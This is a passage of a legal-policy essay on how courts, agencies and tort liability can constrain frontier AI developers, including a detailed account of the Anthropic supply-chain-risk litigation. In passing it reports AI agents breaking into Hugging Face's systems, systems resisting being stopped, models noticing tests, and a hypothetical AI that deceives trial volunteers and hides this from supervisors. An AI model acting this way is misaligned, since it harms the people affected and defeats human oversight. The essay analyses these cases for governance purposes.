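- In March 2025, a federal judge in California refused to bar Anthropic from training future models on music publishers' song lyrics. The publishers had not shown irreparable harm or clearly defined which songs the order would cover.
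- In May 2025, a German appeals court refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

This kind of order restricts the data a developer can train on, but not how capable or dangerous the resulting model is. No judge appears to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training on the grounds that a model might cause a catastrophe.

A request about a specific test would be more promising. Suppose Hugging Face asked a judge to forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests with safeguards off unless someone monitored them live. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face's systems, and live monitoring costs little. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him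 again. OpenAI would argue that it has repaired its test systems and that its agents are unlikely to attack Hugging Face again.

### Would stopping a release restrict speech?

A developer would probably also argue that an order against releasing a model is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, which is why the order against publishing the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* was unusual.

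Whether a First Amendment objection succeeds depends on what the order forbids. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the amendment to protect AI research papers and probably the algorithms behind a model, but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal judge held in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but stressed that it was not protecting all software. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement, so the question is still open.

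People can learn a programmer's ideas by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so an order against publishing weights looks more like a restriction on a machine. A developer could reply that publishing weights helps other scientists study the model, and that users have a right to receive what it writes.

Mark and Scher think that a government licensing system for models could survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it has proper procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify a ban promptly before a judge. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

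Unlike a license, an injunction involves a judge from the start. But a preliminary injunction can still silence someone before the judge has finally decided whether the speech is protected. A plaintiff could reduce this problem by asking the judge to restrict conduct, for example with an order to keep test agents off the internet, which restricts nobody's speech. Forbidding a chatbot to discuss biology would restrict a lot of speech, most of it harmless.

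### Deleting a model

If a developer has already built a model unlawfully, an order to stop training comes too late. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with this by making companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Perez describes the 2021 order that gave the company 90 days to delete the facial data and any models or algorithms it had developed with that data.

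The FTC also accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. A court order in February 2024 required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

Both companies had to swear under penalty of perjury that they had complied, but an outsider can't easily check this. A company can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognize. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one computer, but not that nobody has another copy. A ban on using the model is much easier to check when the use is public, as with cameras in a shop, than when it happens inside a developer's offices.

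Deletion orders also have uncertain limits. Frontier developers use their models to write code and to produce training material for later models. If a judge ordered a developer to delete everything derived "in whole or in part" from an unlawful model, the order might cover most of what the company had built since. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the destruction of its models that contain Times articles, so a judge may face this problem.

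Destroying a dangerous model could also destroy evidence that victims need in other lawsuits. A judge could instead order the developer to encrypt the model and give the key to a neutral custodian, though hidden copies could still exist.

### Supervision and contempt

A judge can also let a company continue under conditions. The company often agrees to these conditions in a consent decree, as Volkswagen did over its emissions. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts who could inspect the company's source code and question its staff. The supervision lasted until 2011.

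A similar decree for a frontier developer could require live monitoring of every hacking test, a named person with authority to stop a test, and regular reports from outside evaluators. It would have to cover types of tests rather than named models, because a named model might be obsolete within months. Judges can change a decree when circumstances change significantly, which is useful because AI changes quickly. But a decree's effectiveness depends on the people checking compliance, and a judge with hundreds of other cases can't read an AI agent's logs.

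A company that disobeys an injunction or decree can be held in contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge can fine the company until it complies or make it compensate the other side. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience.

Epic Games' dispute with Apple shows how a company can follow an order's wording while defeating its purpose. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later oversaw *Musk v. OpenAI*, ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases through them. It also restricted where the links could appear and showed customers a warning screen that the judge found was designed to deter them. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on those purchases.

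According to Perez, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention the conduct in question. If the Court rules that it can't, judges will have to anticipate more kinds of evasion when they write injunctions.

Federal rules require an injunction to describe the acts it forbids or requires in reasonable detail, so a judge couldn't simply order a developer to "make the model safe". Writing a precise enough order would be difficult with AI. If a judge ordered a developer to "monitor" its test agents, the developer could install software that raises alarms nobody reads. A better order would say what the software must detect, how quickly a person must respond, and when the test must stop.

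### How often courts stop AI systems

An order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. Perez argues that stopping a machine depends on four questions: what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Having a stop button settles only the first. In February 2026, for example, a man became trapped at the bottom of a subway escalator in Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

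AI agents are hard to stop because they can run on several companies' computers and may work around an attempt to stop them. Stopping one suddenly can also cause damage, for example if it has moved only half of a hospital's records to a new system. A judge would therefore need to specify which activities must end, in what order, and what the developer must prove before resuming them.

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used 80 to develop his categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400. He settled disagreements using rules set in advance and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

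The two systems agreed 91 percent of the time on which incidents to keep, 80 percent on what had stopped the AI system, and 60 percent on whether a stop would have been feasible. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the findings about feasibility are the least reliable of the three.

Nobody and nothing stopped the AI system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. The other 241 break down as follows:

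| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organization, such as the developer | 76 |
| A government agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff | 32 |

Courts accounted for 17 percent of the stops and about 3 percent of all the incidents. In 28 of the 41 court cases, the judge relied on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law. For example, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. The other 13 cases rested on private claims such as negligence or breach of contract.

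The 80 percent figure does not mean that courts missed hundreds of chances, because many incidents, such as car crashes, ended before anyone could have asked for an order. Perez also did not count a product's withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. And the database will miss many dangers that someone stopped quietly.

In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop would have been possible but that something necessary was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in the other 126. The result depends partly on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal failures because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove them.

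The pattern reversed for autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, most involving vehicles or robots. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, Grok kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

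## Can courts make governments act on AI risk, or strike down what they do?

An injunction against one frontier developer doesn't bind its competitors, but a government agency can make rules for all of them. Courts keep agencies within the law through judicial review. American judges are much more willing to strike down an agency's actions than to order an idle agency to act, so judicial review has so far helped developers resisting the government more than people who want stronger safeguards.

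### How American courts review agencies

The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people injured by a federal agency's decision ask a judge to set it aside. The agency's action must be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. If the Commerce Department proposed a rule on testing frontier models, a developer would have to wait for the final version before suing.

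There is usually no trial. The judge reads the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, and the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision with reasons they thought of later. The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then canceled the rule because drivers could easily detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that canceling it was arbitrary, since the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if its explanation contradicts its own evidence. But a judge must uphold a reasonable decision even if another one would have been better.

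The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves. For the previous 40 years, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

*Loper Bright* makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old statute to AI. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the statute allowed the requirement. A judge deciding that question today would not have to accept the government's reading of the statute. The ruling can also help people who want stricter regulation, because an agency can no longer avoid a duty by choosing a narrow reading that is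 merely plausible.

### When an agency does nothing

The APA also lets a judge compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court has interpreted this power narrowly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions, and it refused. The Court held that judges normally can't review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and money. They can review it if Congress has specified when the agency must enforce the law.

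In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), campaigners sued to make the Bureau of Land Management stop off-road vehicles from damaging land that might become a protected wilderness. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for protection. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a judge can compel only a specific action that the law requires. This statute set a goal but let the bureau choose the means, and the justices did not want judges supervising its daily work.

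*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best precedent for people who want courts to make an agency act. Environmental groups had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It refused, partly because it preferred other climate policies. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that judges can review an agency's refusal to make rules, but only deferentially. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate car emissions it judged dangerous to the public, so preferring other policies was not a lawful reason to refuse. The agency found in 2009 that the gases were dangerous and regulated cars the following year, but it revoked the finding in February 2026.

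Someone asking a federal court to force action on frontier AI would have no comparable statute to cite. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law specifying when it must test a model or what it must do if the results are bad. An executive order is a poor substitute because these orders normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court, and the APA does not cover the president. For example, nobody could sue to make prosecutors follow the June 2026 order to prioritize AI-assisted hacking cases.

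A future statute would therefore need to give agencies precise duties for courts to enforce. A judge could do little to enforce an instruction to "promote safe AI". But Congress could require an agency to decide, within 60 days of learning that a model had escaped its developer's control, whether the developer must stop using it. A judge could enforce that deadline and review the agency's reasons, though the agency would still make the decision.

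From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the safety incidents that developers report. A state court could probably order the office to publish a missing summary, but it could not order the attorney general to sue a developer.

### Judging technical predictions

Agencies that regulate a new technology often have to predict dangers that nobody has measured. In the 1970s, federal nuclear regulators had to decide how much weight to give radioactive waste when licensing power plants. Their main evidence that the waste would be safe was a 20-page statement by one official, whom opponents could not cross-examine. An appeals court found the hearing inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that judges can't require more elaborate procedures than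 Congress did. If an agency assessed frontier models without letting outside experts question the developers, a judge could not require that step just because it would improve the assessment.

The final waste rule assumed that permanent storage, which the United States still lacks for this waste, would release no radioactivity. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, again unanimously, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The regulators had acknowledged the uncertainty and partly offset the optimistic assumption by overestimating other releases. The Court added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

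Courts' deference to agencies has limits, though. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department halted new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which idled 33 rigs. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the halt in June because the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. The department's report also implied that outside engineers supported the halt, but several of them said they had not.

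About three weeks later, the department issued a new halt that covered much the same rigs, with a fuller explanation and more evidence. It lifted that halt in October. The judge held the department in contempt for defying the first ruling, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because the ruling had blocked only the original halt.

An agency that paused frontier training after an accident could expect a similar lawsuit. If it stopped every training run above 10^26 calculations because one developer's agents had escaped, it would have to explain why the same thing could happen at other companies and why it had chosen that threshold. *Hornbeck* suggests that a hasty pause would fail in court but that the agency could quickly issue a better one, if a statute allowed it to order pauses at all.

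### Why the Defense Department excluded Anthropic

The most important American cases about a government and a frontier developer arose from a dispute over two contract restrictions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. As Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Defense Department to use Claude for work such as offensive hacking, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

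On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on March 3.

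On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the newer statute to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
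| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" the product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
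| Notice | The government had to hear Anthropic first | A hearing afterward was enough |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the two wider bans on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's explanation came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut it.

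The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage the next version of Claude. But the department and its contractors test every new version and decide when to install it, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The judge held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, so it doesn't cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but even with the greatest deference, she found no basis for suspecting sabotage. The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained why less drastic measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's own rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

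She found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael dated the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Government agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

The social media post also counted as a final action, because Hegseth had called the decision final and contractors risked losing military work if they ignored it. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors. On free speech, the judge relied partly on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

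The judge did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the president had no constitutional power to order the government-wide ban, and she left the department free to buy AI from someone else. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

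### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. The department was also unsure whether Claude would work when needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use it in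 an operation abroad.

Judge Lin had found the same kinds of events much less alarming. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in the operation abroad.

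The two courts also had to apply different definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something. This required no bad motive, since the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not persuade the majority either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using old ones forever.

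According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The majority also held that any mistake over advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since received the department's evidence and failed to change the department's mind.

The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even if Anthropic had kept quiet, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the department gave it contracts, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department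 acted only when the company refused the contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other words in the list, and concluded that it covers only deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not decide the free speech question.

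### Which court had the better argument?

The majority's reading fits the words "any person", which Congress used in 2018 instead of "an adversary". But it is so broad that almost any frontier developer that insisted on limits could qualify as a risk, because they all shape their next models through training. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but judges who defer heavily on that question will rarely disagree.

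Judge Lin's ruling is well supported by the evidence she had, particularly Michael's email and the government's changing explanation. But her conclusion about sabotage depended on the government's failure to show that testing might miss it. Better-prepared lawyers could have cited research showing that models often recognize when they are being tested. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing. That opacity is a real reason for caution, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

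On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that suspected foreign terrorist organizations get more notice than Anthropic did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

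For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Protecting a developer and enforcing its safeguards

Both courts ruled on how far the government could go in penalizing Anthropic for keeping two restrictions. They did not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons or whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, developers that want military contracts will have a strong reason to drop such restrictions. They will be freer to keep them if Judge Lin's reasoning prevails, but no court will make them do so.

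Anthropic could get into court easily because it had lost business, the government had taken a final action, and two statutes limited what the government could do. A person who fears that Anthropic's next model will be dangerous has none of these advantages. The same rules would protect a developer with weak safeguards. If an agency ordered that developer to improve its monitoring, the developer could challenge the agency's evidence, procedure and reading of the statute, just as Anthropic did. A court that deferred to the government as heavily as the D.C. Circuit did would help it impose a safeguard on national security grounds, as well as punish a company for having one.

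### The June 2026 export-control directive

No court appears to have examined the Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Access to the models returned within three weeks, so the dispute ended before a lawsuit could make much progress.

If the directive's undisclosed legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic would have had trouble challenging it, because the act exempts most export-control decisions from review under the APA. The company could still have argued that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. A judge would then have had to see the directive, although the government could have used the state secrets privilege to withhold some of its reasons.

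Anthropic could sue over the directive now only if it showed that the dispute was not over. Courts normally dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the order, but they make an exception for short-lived orders likely to affect the same company again. The directive therefore shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market for weeks without explaining its authority to a judge, at least if the developer complies.

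### Review in Europe

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a statute that gives a public authority power over frontier models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, require it to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or even increase a fine, which is more than an American court reviewing an agency can usually do.

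EU judges give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusions. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates that it believed had shut out a competitor. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2024. The case took 15 years, long enough for a frontier developer to replace its models dozens of times.

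Making the Commission act is much harder. If it declined to investigate a dangerous model, a worried citizen would usually have no right to sue, because the decision would concern the developer. Under EU law, people who challenge a measure addressed to someone else must generally show that it affects them differently from everyone else. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court of Justice used this rule to reject a suit by families who wanted stronger EU climate targets. The rule makes it hardest to sue over dangers that threaten everyone equally, as an AI catastrophe would.

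A British court has already enforced a duty to check an AI system. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had used face recognition unlawfully, partly because it had not properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police from their own legal duty. A government body that buys a frontier model could face the same problem if the developer won't let it run the necessary checks.

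### Climate rulings as a model

European judges have sometimes relied on human rights law to order governments to protect people from future harm. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch supreme court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court reasoned that climate change threatened the rights to life and to private and family life, but it let the government choose how to make the cuts. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic.

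In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women won a similar case in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against 46 countries. The court ruled 16 to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, because it had not set a proper limit on its total emissions and had missed its own targets. Four women who sued as individuals failed to show that climate change affected them severely enough, but the court allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf.

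An association could similarly argue that a government has let companies develop dangerous AI models without any plan for preventing a disaster. It could draw support from an older case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), in which methane exploded at a rubbish dump near Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that governments must regulate dangerous activities and act on known risks to life.

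But judges in the climate cases had much better evidence than judges in an AI case would. Governments had jointly approved scientific reports on climate change, agreed to limit warming, and published figures for their own emissions. There is no agreed measure of how much danger a frontier model adds, so a court could not order a government to cut it by 25 percent. Most leading developers are also in the United States, and a Swiss court can't order the Swiss government to control what they do there.

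Critics also object that judges who set climate policy are taking over the work of elected politicians. Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought the majority had gone beyond what the human rights treaty allowed. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament then declared that Switzerland was already doing enough, and the court cannot make parliament pass a law. The objection would be stronger for AI, because experts disagree more about the danger and the remedy.

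A narrower request would avoid some of these problems. The association could ask a court to order the government to assess a particular risk, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and publish a plan to address it. The judges could check whether the plan existed and whether officials had considered the main evidence, without deciding how dangerous AI is.

American courts are unlikely to follow the European ones. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by 21 young people who wanted a national plan to reduce emissions. The judges accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs, but concluded that a court had no power to order or supervise such a plan.

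## Does the prospect of being sued make developers safer?

Courts rarely order a company to halt a risky activity or an agency to act. Much of their influence on safeguards therefore has to come from the threat of damages. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. Researchers have found mixed evidence for this theory in studies of doctors and small aircraft. In principle, the incentive is weakest for disasters that would cost more than the developer owns.

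### Why damages should encourage care

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability corrects the problem by making the developer pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the damages it would prevent. Officials don't have to choose the safeguard, which helps when the developer understands its model far better than they do.

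The theory holds only if victims can trace the harm to the developer, they sue, the damages match their losses, and the developer can pay. Medicine can fall far short of these conditions. *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reports that only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. At those rates, roughly one negligent injury in 60 leads to compensation.

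Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may never learn that AI was involved in harming them, for example when a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they consider full liability unfair or harmful to society. Cases can take years, although the prospect of a long, expensive lawsuit can itself make a company more careful.

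### When the loss exceeds the developer's assets

In the Hand formula example, a developer could spend $400 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent. The safeguard prevents $600 million of expected harm, so society gains if the developer buys it.

But suppose the developer has only $100 billion to lose. The disaster would bankrupt it, and it would pay only $100 billion, however much more the victims had lost. To the developer, the safeguard is worth 0.06 percent of $100 billion, or $60 million, so it skips it. It would need assets of about $667 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. Even a company with $1 trillion would skip the safeguard if the victims had only a 50 percent chance of winning, because the safeguard would then be worth only $300 million to it.

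Negligence law gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive than strict liability does. If a jury would excuse a developer that had bought the safeguard, buying it eliminates the company's entire expected liability of $100 million (0.1 percent of $100 billion). That is still much less than $400 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule gives a company enough reason to prevent a harm that would bankrupt it.

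The threat of damages can even make a company more reckless. A developer that has caused a ruinous accident may have years before a court rules. Ramakrishnan warns that it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants juries to charge developers for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million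 in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

The extra award is 200 times the actual harm, which would be hard to defend in an American court. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above nine times the actual harm would be constitutional. Weil can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the plaintiff was the one who would have suffered the potential loss. Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks a legislature is more likely to do so than a court.

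The award may also be too small. Suppose ten developers each take the same 0.2 percent risk, but only one has an accident that reveals it. Together they have imposed $20 billion of expected harm, but the court awards only $2 billion. To make developers expect to pay for the full risk, the award would have to be ten times larger, which might bankrupt the company.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that accidents closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that an occasional huge award is an unreliable guide to what developers should fix. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. A jury at least knows how one system failed, while a regulator has to set rules before seeing any failure.

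More troubling, developers might prevent the small accidents that reveal a danger without reducing the danger itself. For example, a company could train an agent never to deceive trial volunteers while leaving it willing to deceive its supervisors about something larger. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A jury would struggle to judge that. He also concedes that his plan works poorly if developers expect few near misses before a catastrophe.

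### Insurance and personal liability

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Before releasing a model, a developer would need to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. This would give a cautious outsider a say in the decision, and the developer would start paying for the risk before anyone is hurt.

Insurers have limited assets too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market. It suggests that the government could charge developers premiums based on risk and spend the money on safety, since it would end up paying for an enormous disaster anyway. To set the premiums, the government would have to estimate the risk.

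Insurance encourages care only if careful companies pay less. Engstrom notes that a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on how often patients have sued the doctor. If insurers can't tell which developers are careful, compulsory coverage could raise every developer's costs without rewarding care. If nobody will sell the coverage, the requirement in effect bans any developer that can't insure itself. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford or even find insurance during the 1980s because liability had become so uncertain.

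Some insurers are already trying to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A month earlier, it reported that OpenAI had secured coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Exclusions may lead business customers to examine a model more closely, but they don't reward a developer for any particular safeguard.

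Bankruptcy matters less if the people who made the decision also have to pay. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and senior managers personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. The same could apply if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly caused the disaster. The fear of losing a personal fortune might be enough to deter directors, even though none could pay $1 trillion. Companies usually insure and reimburse their directors, so a statute would have to limit both. Personal liability might also discourage cautious people from joining the board.

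### What happened when states limited malpractice damages

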